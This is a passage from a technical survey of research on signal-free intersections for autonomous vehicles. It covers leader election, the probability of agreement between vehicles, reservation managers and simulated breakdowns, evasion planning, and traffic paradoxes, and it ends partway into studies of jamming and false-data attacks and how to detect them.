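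In *A Networking Perspective on Self-Organizing Intersection Management*, Sommer, Hagenauer and Dressler worked out a procedure for electing a leader. A car that comes within 100 metres of the intersection and finds no leader broadcasts an announcement with its distance and an election number. The other cars reply with their distances. After three seconds, the car that started the election names the closest car as leader, using identification numbers to break ties. If several elections start at once, the election number and then the vehicle number determine which one continues.

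The leader first gives its own lane a red light so that it doesn't drive away immediately. It then gives a green light to the lane with the most cars. When the leader crosses, it passes the role to the car nearest the intersection.

If two cars both act as leader, they may broadcast conflicting signals, which threatens safety. If every car assumes there is a leader when there is none, no car receives a green light, and the intersection loses liveness. In the simulation, cars dropped a neighbour from their records after five seconds without a message from it, and electing a new leader took another three, so a lost handover message could leave the intersection without a signal for about eight seconds.

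Sommer and colleagues counted how often more than one leader was active while a car crossed. This happened in less than 1 per cent of crossings at simple intersections with a clear view, but in up to 23 per cent on a realistic map of streets around the University of Innsbruck. A perfect election, which always produced a single leader, shortened travel times by at most 5 per cent. The extra leader usually lasted only briefly or was too far away to interfere. But travel time is a poor measure of the danger, because two cars that both have a green light lose no time unless they collide.

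*Leader selection in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (Zhang, Jacquemot and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol without a separate election. Every car starts by declaring itself leader and broadcasting its details. When a car receives the details of a better candidate, it adopts that candidate and passes the message on, until only one leader is left. The leader's repeated messages serve as a heartbeat. If they stop, every car declares itself leader again and the process restarts. A better candidate that arrives later does not replace a working leader, because each change of leader creates a gap.

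In simulation, the cars had a single agreed leader 97 to 98 per cent of the time, and choosing a new one took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average. An ordinary traffic light controlled the simulated cars, so none relied on the elected leader to cross safely. In a virtual traffic light, where the leader would control the crossing, several cars may act as leader at once while a new one is being chosen. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 12.5 metres in half a second. Cars would therefore have to treat every change of leader as a red light in all directions.

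An election can also include a check on its result. In *Leader Election and Group Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Network* (Nie, 2016), the first version of the protocol has each car announce the leader it has chosen. If a car receives a name that differs from its own choice, it broadcasts an Abort, and the car that started the election tries again 0.2 seconds later. This catches many mistakes, but the announcement or the Abort can also be lost, so the generals' problem remains.

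### The chance of disagreement

Since some disagreement is unavoidable, Negin Fathollahnejad (whose name also appears as Fathollah Nejad Asl) and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden calculated how likely it is. In *On reliability analysis of leader election protocols for virtual traffic lights*, Fathollah Nejad Asl, Villani and colleagues (2013) found that the probability of disagreement depends on the number of vehicles, the number of rounds, the rate of message loss, and the rule each vehicle uses to make its final decision.

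*Reliability Analysis of Consensus in Cooperative Transport Systems* (Villani, Fathollahnejad and colleagues, 2013) describes the algorithm, in which each vehicle proposes a number and the highest number wins. In every round, each vehicle broadcasts the highest number it has received so far and a list of the vehicles whose proposals have reached it, directly or through others. Under the optimistic rule, a vehicle whose list is complete after the last round selects the winner, assuming that every other vehicle's list is complete too. A vehicle with an incomplete list aborts. No vehicle can select the wrong winner, so disagreement means some vehicles select the winner while others abort.

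For two vehicles, the calculation is short. Let q be the chance of losing a message and R the number of rounds. A vehicle aborts only if all R messages from the other one go missing, which has probability q^R if losses are independent. Disagreement means that exactly one of the two aborts:

P(disagreement) = 2q^R (1 − q^R)

| Rounds | 10% of messages lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
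| 2 | 2.0% | 37.5% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 11.7% | 45.1% |
| 9 | 0.0000002% | 0.4% | 47.5% |

Extra rounds make disagreement much less likely when losses are moderate, but more likely when nearly every message is lost, because they give one car a chance to complete its list while the other still fails. The probability of disagreement peaks at 50 per cent regardless of the number of rounds, but with more rounds the peak occurs at a higher rate of loss.

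Villani and colleagues found much the same for three to five vehicles. They used PRISM, a program that can calculate the probability of each outcome by checking every state a system can reach. With two rounds, the model had 13,846 states for three vehicles and about 3.3 million for four, so they used simulation for four and five. Going from two rounds to four moved the peak but did not lower it much. Adding vehicles raised the peak, to as much as 80 per cent with five.

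A pessimistic rule does not take the other vehicles' lists for granted, so it aborts more readily. *On probabilistic analysis of disagreement in synchronous consensus protocols* (Fathollah Nejad Asl, Villani and colleagues, 2014) reports that the optimistic rule produced less disagreement when message loss was below a threshold somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Above that threshold the pessimistic rule produced less, and its peak disagreement was generally lower. *Probabilistic Analysis of a 1-of-n Selection Algorithm* (2013) describes a compromise, the "moderately pessimistic" rule, which had the lowest peak of the three in most configurations without causing vehicles to abort too often. A designer therefore has to know how high message loss will get before choosing a rule.

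Nie objects that these calculations use one fixed rate of loss for all messages. On a road, the rate rises with distance and with the number of cars transmitting at once. The calculations also assume that messages fail independently, which is even more generous. If a building between two cars blocks one message, it may block all nine, and the tiny figure in the bottom row of the table would no longer apply.

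The calculations above also assume that every vehicle knows how many others are taking part. Fathollah Nejad Asl, Pathan and Karlsson drop this assumption in *On the Probability of Unsafe Disagreement in Group Formation Algorithms* (2016), where each vehicle estimates the number using cameras or roadside sensors. They distinguish safe from unsafe disagreement, and the unsafe kind occurred only when a vehicle's estimate was too low. Suppose that four cars are approaching but each counts only two. Two pairs that cannot receive each other's messages could then each form what looks like a complete group and elect a leader. If the estimate is too high, the cars wait for one that doesn't exist and then abort, which only delays them. For this purpose, a sensor that sometimes reports nonexistent cars is better than one that sometimes misses real ones.

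### Disagreement for one round at most

A protocol can make disagreement brief instead of making it rare. *How to Stop Disagreeing and Start Cooperating* (Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone, 2018) gives each vehicle two modes. In cooperative mode, a vehicle relies on data from the others and can drive closer to them. In autonomous mode, which is the fallback, it relies only on its own sensors and keeps a larger distance.

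Vehicles exchange messages in rounds, and each message contains the sender's current mode, position and speed. At the end of a round, a vehicle chooses cooperative mode for the next round only if it has received data from every other vehicle and they all report the same mode as its own. Otherwise it chooses autonomous mode.

Suppose a lost message leaves cars 1 and 2 in autonomous mode while cars 3 and 4 are still in cooperative mode. During that round, car 3 should receive "autonomous" from car 1. If the message arrives, the modes don't match, so car 3 switches to autonomous mode. If it doesn't arrive, car 3's data are incomplete, so it switches anyway. The same applies to car 4. Cars 1 and 2 stay autonomous because they either receive a different mode from cars 3 and 4 or receive nothing. By the next round, all four cars are in autonomous mode, regardless of which messages are lost.

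The protocol is consistent with the impossibility proof, which rules out guaranteeing agreement in every round. It guarantees agreement in at least one of any two consecutive rounds. While the channel stays bad, disagreement can return every second round, because after a round in which all the cars are autonomous, only those that receive every message will switch to cooperative mode. The vehicles must therefore be able to tolerate a round of mixed modes, repeatedly if necessary.

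A round has to last longer than the maximum message delay plus twice the largest difference between clocks. If the maximum delay is 100 milliseconds and clocks differ by at most 5, a round must last more than 110 milliseconds. Morales-Ponce and colleagues simulated longer rounds so that cars could send each message several times. With rounds of 260 milliseconds and about 14 per cent of packets lost on average, two cars spent 82 per cent of the time in cooperative mode, three cars 94 per cent, and four or more 98 per cent. Larger groups cooperated more of the time because the cars relayed one another's messages.

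The figure for two cars is surprisingly low. Each car could send a message four times per round. If each copy had independently had a 14 per cent chance of being lost, all four would have failed only about four times in 10,000, and the two cars would have cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time. Either the loss rate was much higher in the two-car runs or the losses came in bunches, which would support Nie's objection to fixed rates.

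The proof requires honest vehicles and a correct list of participants. Morales-Ponce and colleagues assume a separate service maintains this list, and they acknowledge that such services sometimes need to solve an agreement problem themselves. If a car's radio fails, the other cars stay in autonomous mode until the service removes that car from the list.

Their worked example is a platoon, a line of cars driving close together, where the fallback is to drop back. They also suggest intersections, where a fallback is harder to design. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 5.2 metres in a 260-millisecond round. A car that can still stop before the line can safely switch to autonomous mode, but one that is too close to stop needs a plan that is already safe without further messages, such as the failsafe manoeuvres of Kowshik, Caveney and Kumar.

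### Replacing the stop sign

In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) tested an earlier version of the leaderless scheme in Dresner's thesis. This version uses two messages, Claim and Cancel.

A car listens as it approaches and starts broadcasting only within 75 metres of the intersection. It then claims the earliest period in which no existing Claim would outrank its own, and repeats the Claim continually. Each car acts on the latest message it has received from every other car, so the protocol needs no replies. A car may enter only if no current Claim outranks its own and it has been broadcasting its Claim for at least 0.4 seconds. It must leave the intersection by the time stated in the Claim.

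As in the thesis, a stopped car has priority over a moving one. Between two moving cars whose paths conflict, the one that would leave the intersection earlier has priority. Between two stopped cars, the one on the right goes first, as at an ordinary four-way stop. If two cars are still tied, one that isn't turning has priority over one that is, and the identification number again breaks any remaining tie. Faster arrivals can repeatedly outrank a moving car, but only until it stops at the line, so the priority for stopped cars helps with liveness. It also gives a car a reason to falsely claim that it has stopped, and VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest spot checks if this becomes a problem.

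They expected occasional lost messages to cause delay without compromising safety, and left tests of communication failure to future work. In his thesis, Dresner acknowledged that a missed Claim can cause a collision. This can happen only if car B, which should give way, misses every copy of the Claim from car A, which has priority. If A broadcasts every tenth of a second (an assumed rate), it sends about four copies in the minimum 0.4 seconds. B would miss all four once in 10,000 times if 10 per cent of messages were lost independently, and once in 16 times if half were lost. If A began broadcasting its Claim from 75 metres away, B would have many more chances to receive it, but a parked truck could block every copy. B's own sensors would then have to prevent the crash.

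The simulated intersection had one lane in each direction, with 15 per cent of cars turning left and 15 per cent turning right. Each result was the average of 20 runs of 30 minutes.

| Traffic (vehicles per second) | Peer-to-peer protocol | Four-way stop | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | Almost no delay | About 3 seconds | About 18 seconds |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Some delay, but cars rarely stop | Overloaded above 0.35 | Better than the stop sign above 0.35 |
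| About 0.7 | Traffic starts to back up | Overloaded | A managed design may be more suitable |

The peer-to-peer protocol caused less delay than either alternative throughout the range tested, and it handled about twice as much traffic as the stop sign. It stops being competitive at about 0.7 vehicles per second, or 2,500 an hour. In heavy traffic, at least one car is nearly always waiting at the line, and its Claim outranks those of all moving cars. Other cars then have to stop before they can get a slot, much as they would at a stop sign, although cars on compatible paths can still cross together. Dresner and Stone's central prototype added less than a tenth of a second of delay at one vehicle per second. Its test was easier because cars could not turn, but the result suggests that a central manager is more useful at busy crossings.

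### Why a manager needs no agreement

A manager can never be certain that a car has received its Confirm, but it doesn't need to be. If the Confirm is lost, the manager holds a slot that the car never uses, which wastes space but is safe. In the two generals problem, by contrast, whichever general attacks alone loses his army.

Cars without a manager could also treat silence as "do not enter", as they do under a manager. Each car would wait for explicit permission from every other car, and a car that had given permission would stay out until the other had crossed. But each car would have to know about every other car that was approaching, and one car with a dead radio could hold up all the others. With a manager, a car needs permission from only one participant, which is always at the same place. The protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues instead treats silence as consent, which keeps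 traffic moving.

| Design | A car that receives no messages | If one participant falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations from a manager | Stays out | If it is a car, its slot may go to waste; if it is the manager, no new car can enter |
| Virtual traffic light | Waits, then starts an election | If it is the leader, there is no signal until the next election |
| Claims | Enters after 0.4 seconds of broadcasting | Other cars may enter its path |
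| Two modes with a fallback | Relies on its own sensors | All cars use the fallback until the silent one is off the list |

The manager's main weakness is that the whole crossing depends on it. If it stops sending messages, cars with reservations can still finish crossing, but no others can enter. A Byzantine manager would be worse, since it could confirm reservations for the same tiles to two cars. A city could guard against this by having four computers vote on each reservation, the number needed to tolerate one Byzantine fault. Cables between the computers would make reliable messages a much more realistic assumption than it is for moving cars. But the extra equipment would add to the cost that led VanMiddlesworth and colleagues to do without a manager at small crossings.

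The peer-to-peer protocol was designed so that the same driver agent could use either system, which makes it an obvious fallback when a manager fails. But a car that stops receiving messages cannot tell whether the manager or its own radio has failed. If it starts to act on Claims while the other cars still follow reservations, it may receive no competing Claim and drive into a slot that the manager has given to another car. Stopping at the line is safe in either case, but if the manager has failed, the cars must agree that it has before they can start crossing under the peer-to-peer protocol.

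## Simulated failures with honest participants

A car can break down in a signal-free intersection even when every message arrives and every participant is honest. In their 2008 workshop paper on mechanical failures, Dresner and Stone simulated such breakdowns and counted how many other cars crashed as a result.

### One stopped car

To start each incident, the simulator picked a random point inside the intersection and stopped the first car to cross either the north–south or the east–west line through that point. That car, and any car that then touched a stopped one, stopped instantly and remained as an obstacle. The simulation ran for another 60 seconds, and Dresner and Stone averaged the number of crashed cars over many incidents.

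They set the traffic close to the intersection's capacity so that it would be full of cars when the failure happened. The rate was five cars a second in total with three lanes in each direction, and ten with six lanes. In separate runs, simulated human drivers controlled 5 per cent of the cars, and traffic was a third as heavy.

The table gives the average number of crashed cars per incident, including the one that the simulator stopped.

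| Manager's response | 3 lanes | 6 lanes | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also sends an alarm, which 60% of cars receive | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Also sends an alarm, which all cars receive | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

When the manager did nothing, cars in the six-lane intersection were still driving into the wreckage a minute after the first crash, because the driver agents ignored their sensors inside the intersection.

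Dresner and Stone had a good reason to make agents ignore their sensors. In the earlier example of two cars on a small grid, car A leaves the shared tile a quarter of a second before car B reaches it. When B is ten metres from that tile, A is still on it, and at 20 metres per second B needs about 25 metres to stop. An ordinary collision-avoidance system would have braked well before then, and B would have missed its slot unnecessarily. An agent that ignores its sensors keeps the slot, but it will also drive into a car that has broken down on the tile.

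The runs with human drivers produced fewer crashes. The simulated humans watched the road and the manager left more room for them, but lighter traffic would also have reduced the number of crashes, and the runs do not show how much each factor contributed.

Nearly all the improvement came from refusing new reservations. This cut the six-lane average from 90.9 to 3.23 and needed no new kind of message. Cars whose requests failed stopped at the line, the first about three seconds after the crash.

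Cars that already held reservations were a harder problem. The manager cannot withdraw a reservation because a driver agent has no incentive to acknowledge losing its slot, as Dresner explains in his thesis. Instead, the manager repeatedly broadcasts an alarm. A car that receives it stays out of the intersection if it can still stop in time, and a car already inside starts using its sensors again. When every car received the alarm, no second car crashed in 60 per cent of the six-lane incidents and 75 per cent of the three-lane ones.

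The remaining crashes were also less violent. Dresner and Stone measured damage roughly, by adding up the squares of the speeds at which cars crashed. In the six-lane intersection, refusing reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the alarm halved what was left.

### Stopping every car

A simple calculation supports Dresner and Stone's warning against ordering every car to stop. Suppose a car enters the six-lane intersection at 25 metres per second just as the alarm sounds. The intersection is 42 metres across (twelve lanes of 3.5 metres each). If the car keeps going, it is clear in about two seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after three seconds, 39 metres in, where cars that missed the alarm can hit it. This could happen even if the original wreck was at the far edge, out of everyone's way.

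Dresner and Stone's driver agent therefore brakes inside the intersection only when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. They add that they could not forbid such braking even if it made things worse overall, because each driver agent looks after its own vehicle.

### The safety claim

Dresner and Stone concluded that their system would probably make driving considerably safer, even though each incident would involve more cars. They assumed that an accident today involves only one vehicle. If an incident in the new system involves N vehicles on average, fewer vehicles crash overall only if the number of incidents falls by more than

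1 − 1/N

For N = 3.23 this is 69 per cent, which they round to 70. They expected a much larger fall, because a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration attributed over 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. If computers prevented all of those, five incidents would remain for every hundred today. With 3.23 vehicles in each, about 16 vehicles would crash instead of 100, which is consistent with their claim that collisions at intersections would fall by more than 80 per cent.

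This calculation assumes that the manager detects a crash instantly. Dresner's thesis tested delays of one, three and five seconds. Each second of delay did about as much harm as 20 per cent of cars missing the alarm, and the two effects were additive. By that rule, a five-second delay with no alarm would lead to about 4.7 crashed cars in six lanes.

| Response in the six-lane intersection | Crashed cars per incident | Fall in incidents needed to break even |
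|---|---|---|
| Immediate, and every car receives the alarm | 1.77 | 44% |
| Immediate, but no car receives the alarm | 3.23 | 69% |
| After five seconds, and no car receives the alarm | About 4.7 | 79% |
| None | 90.9 | 99% |

A 95 per cent fall in incidents would be enough in every case except the last. The claim therefore holds if the manager responds slowly to a crash, but not if it fails to notice the crash. Dresner and Stone suggest that a crashed car could send a distress signal, much as a crash sensor triggers an airbag, with cameras as a slower backup. A missing Done message is a poor sign of a crash because cars don't have to send one.

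The 95 per cent figure is the weaker part of the argument. Accident statistics include only the mechanical failures that led to accidents. Dresner and Stone themselves point out that human drivers leave generous margins, so today a car with a burst tyre may roll to the side of the road. In an intersection where cars routinely pass very close to one another, the same burst tyre could start a pile-up. Faults in the driver agents' software would add incidents that have no equivalent today. At 3.23 cars per incident, the whole advantage would disappear if these failures together caused about six times as many incidents as vehicle and road problems do now.

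Some of the other assumptions might make the new system look worse than it is, because many accidents today involve more than one vehicle and most intersections are smaller and quieter than the simulated one. The claim is plausible for a manager that detects crashes reliably, but the 80 per cent figure depends on a failure rate that nobody had measured.

### Escape plans made in advance

Once the alarm sounds, each car inside the intersection has to avoid a collision on its own. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways this can go wrong. Two cars swerving around the same wreck may misjudge each other's intentions and collide. A car may also have nowhere to go, for example because a slow vehicle is beside the only gap.

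The proposed solution is to plan an emergency response before letting a car in. When a Request arrives, the manager simulates the crossing and, at each time step, models the car suffering one of a list of failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power. It allows for some delay before anyone detects the failure, and calculates which cars will have collided by then. It then searches for instructions that would keep all the other cars from crashing.

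The manager can tell each car to carry on as planned, or to brake as hard as possible while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side. If the manager cannot find a plan for every listed failure, it rejects the Request. Otherwise, it reserves the tiles that the plans would use as well as those on the car's normal path. Plans for different failures can share tiles, since the manager will carry out only one of them.

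The search can be slow. With n cars to direct, there are up to

8ⁿ

combinations for each failure at each moment. Four cars give 4,096 combinations, and ten give more than a billion. Au and colleagues expect n to be small, and their search stops at the first plan that works. But in Dresner and Stone's six-lane tests, ten cars arrived every second. If each took about two seconds to cross, around twenty would have been inside at once.

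Au and colleagues state a theorem that their method handles every listed failure, but they omit the proof for lack of space. The guarantee applies only if the manager detects the failure before a deadline, a workable plan exists, and no other car fails at nearly the same time. The theorem also assumes that crashed cars stay within a fixed circle around the point of impact. Even under these conditions, it does not protect a car that is too close behind the failed one to avoid it. For failures that are not on the list, cars go back to improvising. Au and colleagues saw no obvious way to cover every possible failure except to let only one car into the intersection at a time.

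The published search procedure also appears to contain a misprint that swaps the two kinds of instruction. A program that followed it literally would stop the cars that could safely continue and send the others into the wreck. Testing would probably reveal the mistake quickly, but only if the tests included a breakdown, because the plans have no effect on normal traffic.

The only trial used two small robots. When the first robot's motors cut out in the middle of the intersection, the second robot crashed into it when running without an evasion plan but avoided it when running with one. Au and colleagues did not measure how much the reserved escape space would reduce the intersection's capacity, and left that question to future work.

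### Uncertain positions and dropped packets

Small errors are much more common than breakdowns. In *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2025) simulated cars whose measured positions were off by a few tens of centimetres and whose reports to the manager sometimes failed to arrive.

Their manager treats each car's position as a probability distribution, which spreads out as the car moves and narrows when a new report arrives. For every pair of cars i and j, it plans paths that satisfy

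Pr(‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≤ 4 metres) ≤ ξ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of the two cars' centres and ξ is the risk that the designer is willing to accept. A fixed safety buffer has to be large enough for the worst error it is meant to absorb, whereas this method leaves more room only when the manager is less certain. The manager also decides which cars may use the limited radio channels, giving priority to those whose positions are most uncertain and those already in the area where paths cross.

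Bai and colleagues ran each test 500 times with ξ set at 10 per cent and 5 per cent of reports lost. With 20 cars and plenty of radio channels, a collision occurred in 5 per cent of runs. The closest competing method, which reserves space for one car at a time and widens its margins as errors build up, had collisions in 7 per cent. The difference, 25 runs against 35, could be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer, since all 20 cars got across in about 19 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the competing method. A third method was nearly as fast, at 21 seconds, but had collisions in 11 per cent of runs.

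A shortage of radio channels caused more collisions than occasional lost reports. With only five channels for 20 cars, the collision rate rose from 5 to 9.4 per cent, and the competitor's rose from 7 to 13.8 per cent. With ten channels, losing one report in ten changed the collision rate by only 0.6 percentage points compared with losing none.

These collision rates are far too high for a real road. One collision in 20 runs of 20 cars is one for every 400 cars, or five an hour at an intersection that handles 2,000 cars an hour. Bai and colleagues chose a lenient value of ξ partly to make the methods easier to compare. They also tried stricter values, with the manager handling cars in small batches.

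| Accepted risk ξ | Collisions in 500 runs, 15 cars | Collisions in 500 runs, 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 3 |

The strictest setting had slightly more collisions than the middle one. Bai and colleagues explain that very large margins can leave the planner with no path that satisfies all the constraints. The explanation is reasonable, but differences of one or two collisions are too small to confirm it.

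### Delay when nothing fails

A reservation system can also perform badly when every car and message works perfectly. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) constructed cases in which "first come, first served" causes more delay than traffic lights.

In the simplest case, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side road. In six seconds, the intersection can let through six main-road cars, two side-road cars, or a proportional mix, so each side-road car uses as much capacity as three main-road cars. In each of the first two six-second steps, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road. No more arrive after that.

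A traffic light can clear the main road first, but under "first come, first served" the car that has waited longest goes next, so the two roads share the intersection at every step.

| Step | Traffic light | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 main-road cars | 3 main-road cars, 1 side-road car |
| 2 | 6 main-road cars | 3 main-road cars, 1 side-road car |
| 3 | 2 side-road cars | 3 main-road cars, 1 side-road car |
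| 4 | 2 side-road cars | 3 main-road cars, 1 side-road car |

With the light, the four side-road cars each wait two steps, and nobody else waits:

4 × 12 = 48 seconds

Under "first come, first served", four cars cross without delay, eight wait one step and four wait two:

(8 × 6) + (4 × 12) = 96 seconds

The total delay doubles. The side road's delay falls from 48 seconds to 24, but the main road's rises from zero to 72. No car waits longer than 12 seconds in either case, so the rule does not even prevent unusually long waits.

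Another of their cases involves drivers' choice of route. Cars travelling from A to D can take either a main road or a side road between B and C. The journey takes 140 seconds by the main road and 120 by the side road, but a traffic light at C adds nearly 30 seconds on average to the side-road journey, so drivers prefer the main road and traffic flows freely. If a reservation system replaces the light, the delay at C almost disappears and every driver switches to the side road. The side road can carry only 1,200 cars an hour, but 1,800 arrive, so the queue before B grows by 600 cars every hour. No one switches back to the main road, because drivers must wait in the queue whichever road they take.

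To prevent the queue, the manager at C would have to delay or charge cars from the side road even when no other car needs the space.

Levin and colleagues also simulated parts of Austin, Texas, using traffic data from the regional planning agency. Around the junction of two main roads, the average journey took 26 minutes with traffic lights and 32 with reservations, though reservations did better there in light traffic. On a stretch of the I-35 freeway, with traffic at 70 per cent of the expected level, using reservations to control merging raised the average from 5 minutes to nearly 16. Across the downtown grid, reservations cut the average from 15 minutes to less than 8. The grid has few places where a large road meets a small one, and drivers can avoid a congested intersection by taking a parallel street. These simulations treat each intersection as a few regions with limited capacity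 and do not model individual tiles, so they are evidence only about congestion.

Patel (2019), in *Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that mixing the two systems worked better still in the downtown network. Some arrangements with reservations at fewer than half of the intersections had shorter total travel times than reservations everywhere. Reservations worked best at consecutive intersections along busy roads.

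These failures come from the rule for choosing between cars. Levin and colleagues note that an intersection manager can reproduce any traffic-light schedule, so a reservation system never has to do worse than lights. In his doctoral dissertation, Levin (2017) tested rules that favour movements from long queues into emptier roads, and these rules reduced total travel time on a city network. But a manager that accounts only for traffic at its own intersection would still miss the queue at B.

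### What the simulations leave out

Dresner and Stone's simulator could make a car fail only by stopping it dead. They chose a sudden stop in order to disrupt as much traffic as possible, and they left locked steering, stuck accelerators and failed brakes for later work. Cars in the simulator also stopped the moment they touched, whereas real cars can spin or push each other into other lanes. The average of 1.77 crashed cars therefore covers only sudden stops, simulated with very simple physics.

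Each simulated incident also started with a single car. A patch of ice could send several cars off course within seconds, and a faulty software update could affect every car of the same model. Au and colleagues' evasion plans exclude such cases by assumption.

Very rare collisions are hard to measure even when the simulator is accurate. In the tests by Bai and colleagues with ten cars and ξ at 0.1 per cent, 500 runs produced no collisions. When an event never happens in n independent trials, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

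3/n

If 500 runs of ten cars produce no collisions, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collision rate is still 0.6 per cent of runs, or roughly one collision for every 1,700 cars. Showing that the rate is below one collision per million cars would take about 300,000 such runs without a collision, and the result would still cover only the failures someone had thought to program.

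## Attack studies: jamming, false data and fake vehicles

Random breakdowns and lost messages seldom happen at the worst moment, but an attacker can choose that moment and cause a failure that the designers never simulated. Studies of attacks on intersections begin with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker controls and knows. The attacker may control the radio channel, one vehicle, many false identities or the intersection manager.

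### Jamming

At an intersection with a central manager, a jammer can drown out the radio messages between the cars and the manager without breaking any encryption or knowing what the messages contain. *Securing Signal-free Intersections against Strategic Jamming Attacks* (Bai, Amin and colleagues, 2022) models the effect on traffic.

Their manager updates each car's instructions every δ seconds. The intersection's capacity, in vehicles per second, is

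f = v / (2εδ² + d + βv)

where v is the normal speed, ε the largest random disturbance to a car's motion, d the minimum spacing between cars and β the reaction time. When jamming delays the messages, the manager switches to a longer time step, and the cars must keep farther apart. The time step is squared, so capacity falls quickly as it grows. The table uses invented values: v = 20 metres per second, ε = 1, d = 5 metres and β = 0.5 seconds.

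| Time step | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 4,235 vehicles an hour |
| 2 seconds | 3,130 vehicles an hour |
| 4 seconds | 1,532 vehicles an hour |

Whether a queue gets out of hand depends on how long each attack lasts. In one of the paper's examples, 0.3 cars arrive every second, and the intersection can handle 0.5 normally but only 0.2 under jamming. (The drop to 40 per cent is an assumption.) If p is the share of time under attack, the queue stays finite only if

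0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p > 0.3

so p must be less than two-thirds. If a new attack begins ten seconds after the last one ends, on average, the intersection can cope as long as the average attack lasts less than 20 seconds.

Bai, Amin and colleagues model jamming as a game between an attacker, who chooses how often to jam, and an operator, who chooses how much to spend on either extra capacity or faster recovery. In light traffic, jamming causes no queue, so the attacker does not jam. If attacks are cheap and traffic is heavier, the attacker jams as often as possible and the operator accepts some delay. If attacks are expensive, the game may have no stable outcome, because once the attacker gives up, the operator stops paying for protection and attacking becomes worthwhile again. An operator should therefore be slow to cut security spending just because attacks have stopped.

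The model measures only queues. It assumes that the manager detects the jamming and that all the cars move apart safely, so it cannot show whether an attack would cause a crash in its first second.

### Dropped and delayed requests

Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, a car whose Request disappears stays out of the intersection. *The Impact of Cyberattacks on Safe and Efficient Operations* (McManus, 2021), a Virginia Tech master's thesis, simulates a more damaging version at 18 city intersections where cars reserve their crossings through roadside units. The attacker controls one, six or twelve of these units, and each attempt on a car has a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of success.

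One attack deletes the car's request and makes the car's software record that it has received directions. The car then drives into the intersection as though the way were clear. The other attack lets the car obtain a valid reservation but delays its internal command to speed up by two to five seconds, so the car arrives after its slot. The table gives averages over five runs with a success rate of 75 per cent.

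| Intersections attacked | Journey time, dropped requests | Crashes per run | Journey time, delayed commands | Crashes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 s | 0 | 326 s | 0 |
| 1 | 332 s | 2 | 332 s | 2 |
| 6 | 368 s | 10 | 366 s | 9 |
| 12 | 393 s | 21 | 396 s | 20 |

At worst, journeys took about a fifth longer. The crash counts are less informative, because they mostly reflect how many intersections the attacker controlled. The simulator suspended attacks at an intersection for ten minutes after each crash, so a 25-minute run had time for about two crashes per intersection. Every run with one attacked intersection had one or two crashes, and no run with twelve had more than 23.

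Deleting the request would not have caused these crashes unless the attacker also made the car act as if it had permission. If the manager signs its Confirms, that permission is hard for an outsider to forge, but a signature doesn't help once an attacker has corrupted the car's software. A car could also check just before entering that it can still meet its slot, and cancel if it can't, as Dresner and Stone's rules require. McManus tested no defences, and the simulated cars had little ability to avoid collisions using their own sensors.

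### One car that lies

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied an intersection that still had traffic lights. Cars broadcast their positions and speeds, and I-SIG, a program sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, used this information to time the lights. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent.

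Chen and colleagues assumed that every message carried a valid signature. The attacker used one car under its true identity and falsified only its position and speed. They tried every possible false report on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. In 99.9 per cent of the snapshots, at least one false report increased total delay, by as much as 68.1 per cent. Compared with an intersection that had never installed I-SIG, the delay would be

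(1 − 0.266) × 1.681 = 1.234

or 23.4 per cent worse.

One car could have this much effect, even though the program minimises the total delay of more than a hundred vehicles, because of how far ahead the program plans. The roadside computer has only five to seven seconds to make a plan, so by default it plans two stages ahead, which gives each stream of traffic a single green light. The program tries to serve every reported car during that green light, so one car that reports a very late arrival can keep the light green while everyone else waits. With more stages, the program can leave the late car for the next green light, but this takes more computing power.

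I-SIG is also vulnerable because, until about 95 per cent of cars have radios, it has to estimate where the others are. It infers a queue from the last car that reports having stopped, so a single false report can create a whole line of imaginary cars. Chen and colleagues also simulated a real intersection, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. While the attack was blocking the road, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

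The lights still kept conflicting streams of traffic apart, so these lies caused only delays. A signal-free intersection depends on messages for safety as well. In Dresner and Stone's protocol, for instance, a truck whose Request described a small car would receive too few tiles, and another vehicle could hit it even if both kept exactly to their schedules.

A valid signature proves only who sent a message. To check whether a car is where it claims to be, the receiver needs other evidence, such as a measurement.

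### Comparing messages with measurements

*Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) presents a way for one car to make this comparison. Two cars approach on different roads, and the second adjusts its speed as if the first were directly ahead of it. The second car measures the differences in their speeds and in their distances to the intersection. It also receives the first car's acceleration command by radio, and the attacker alters this value.

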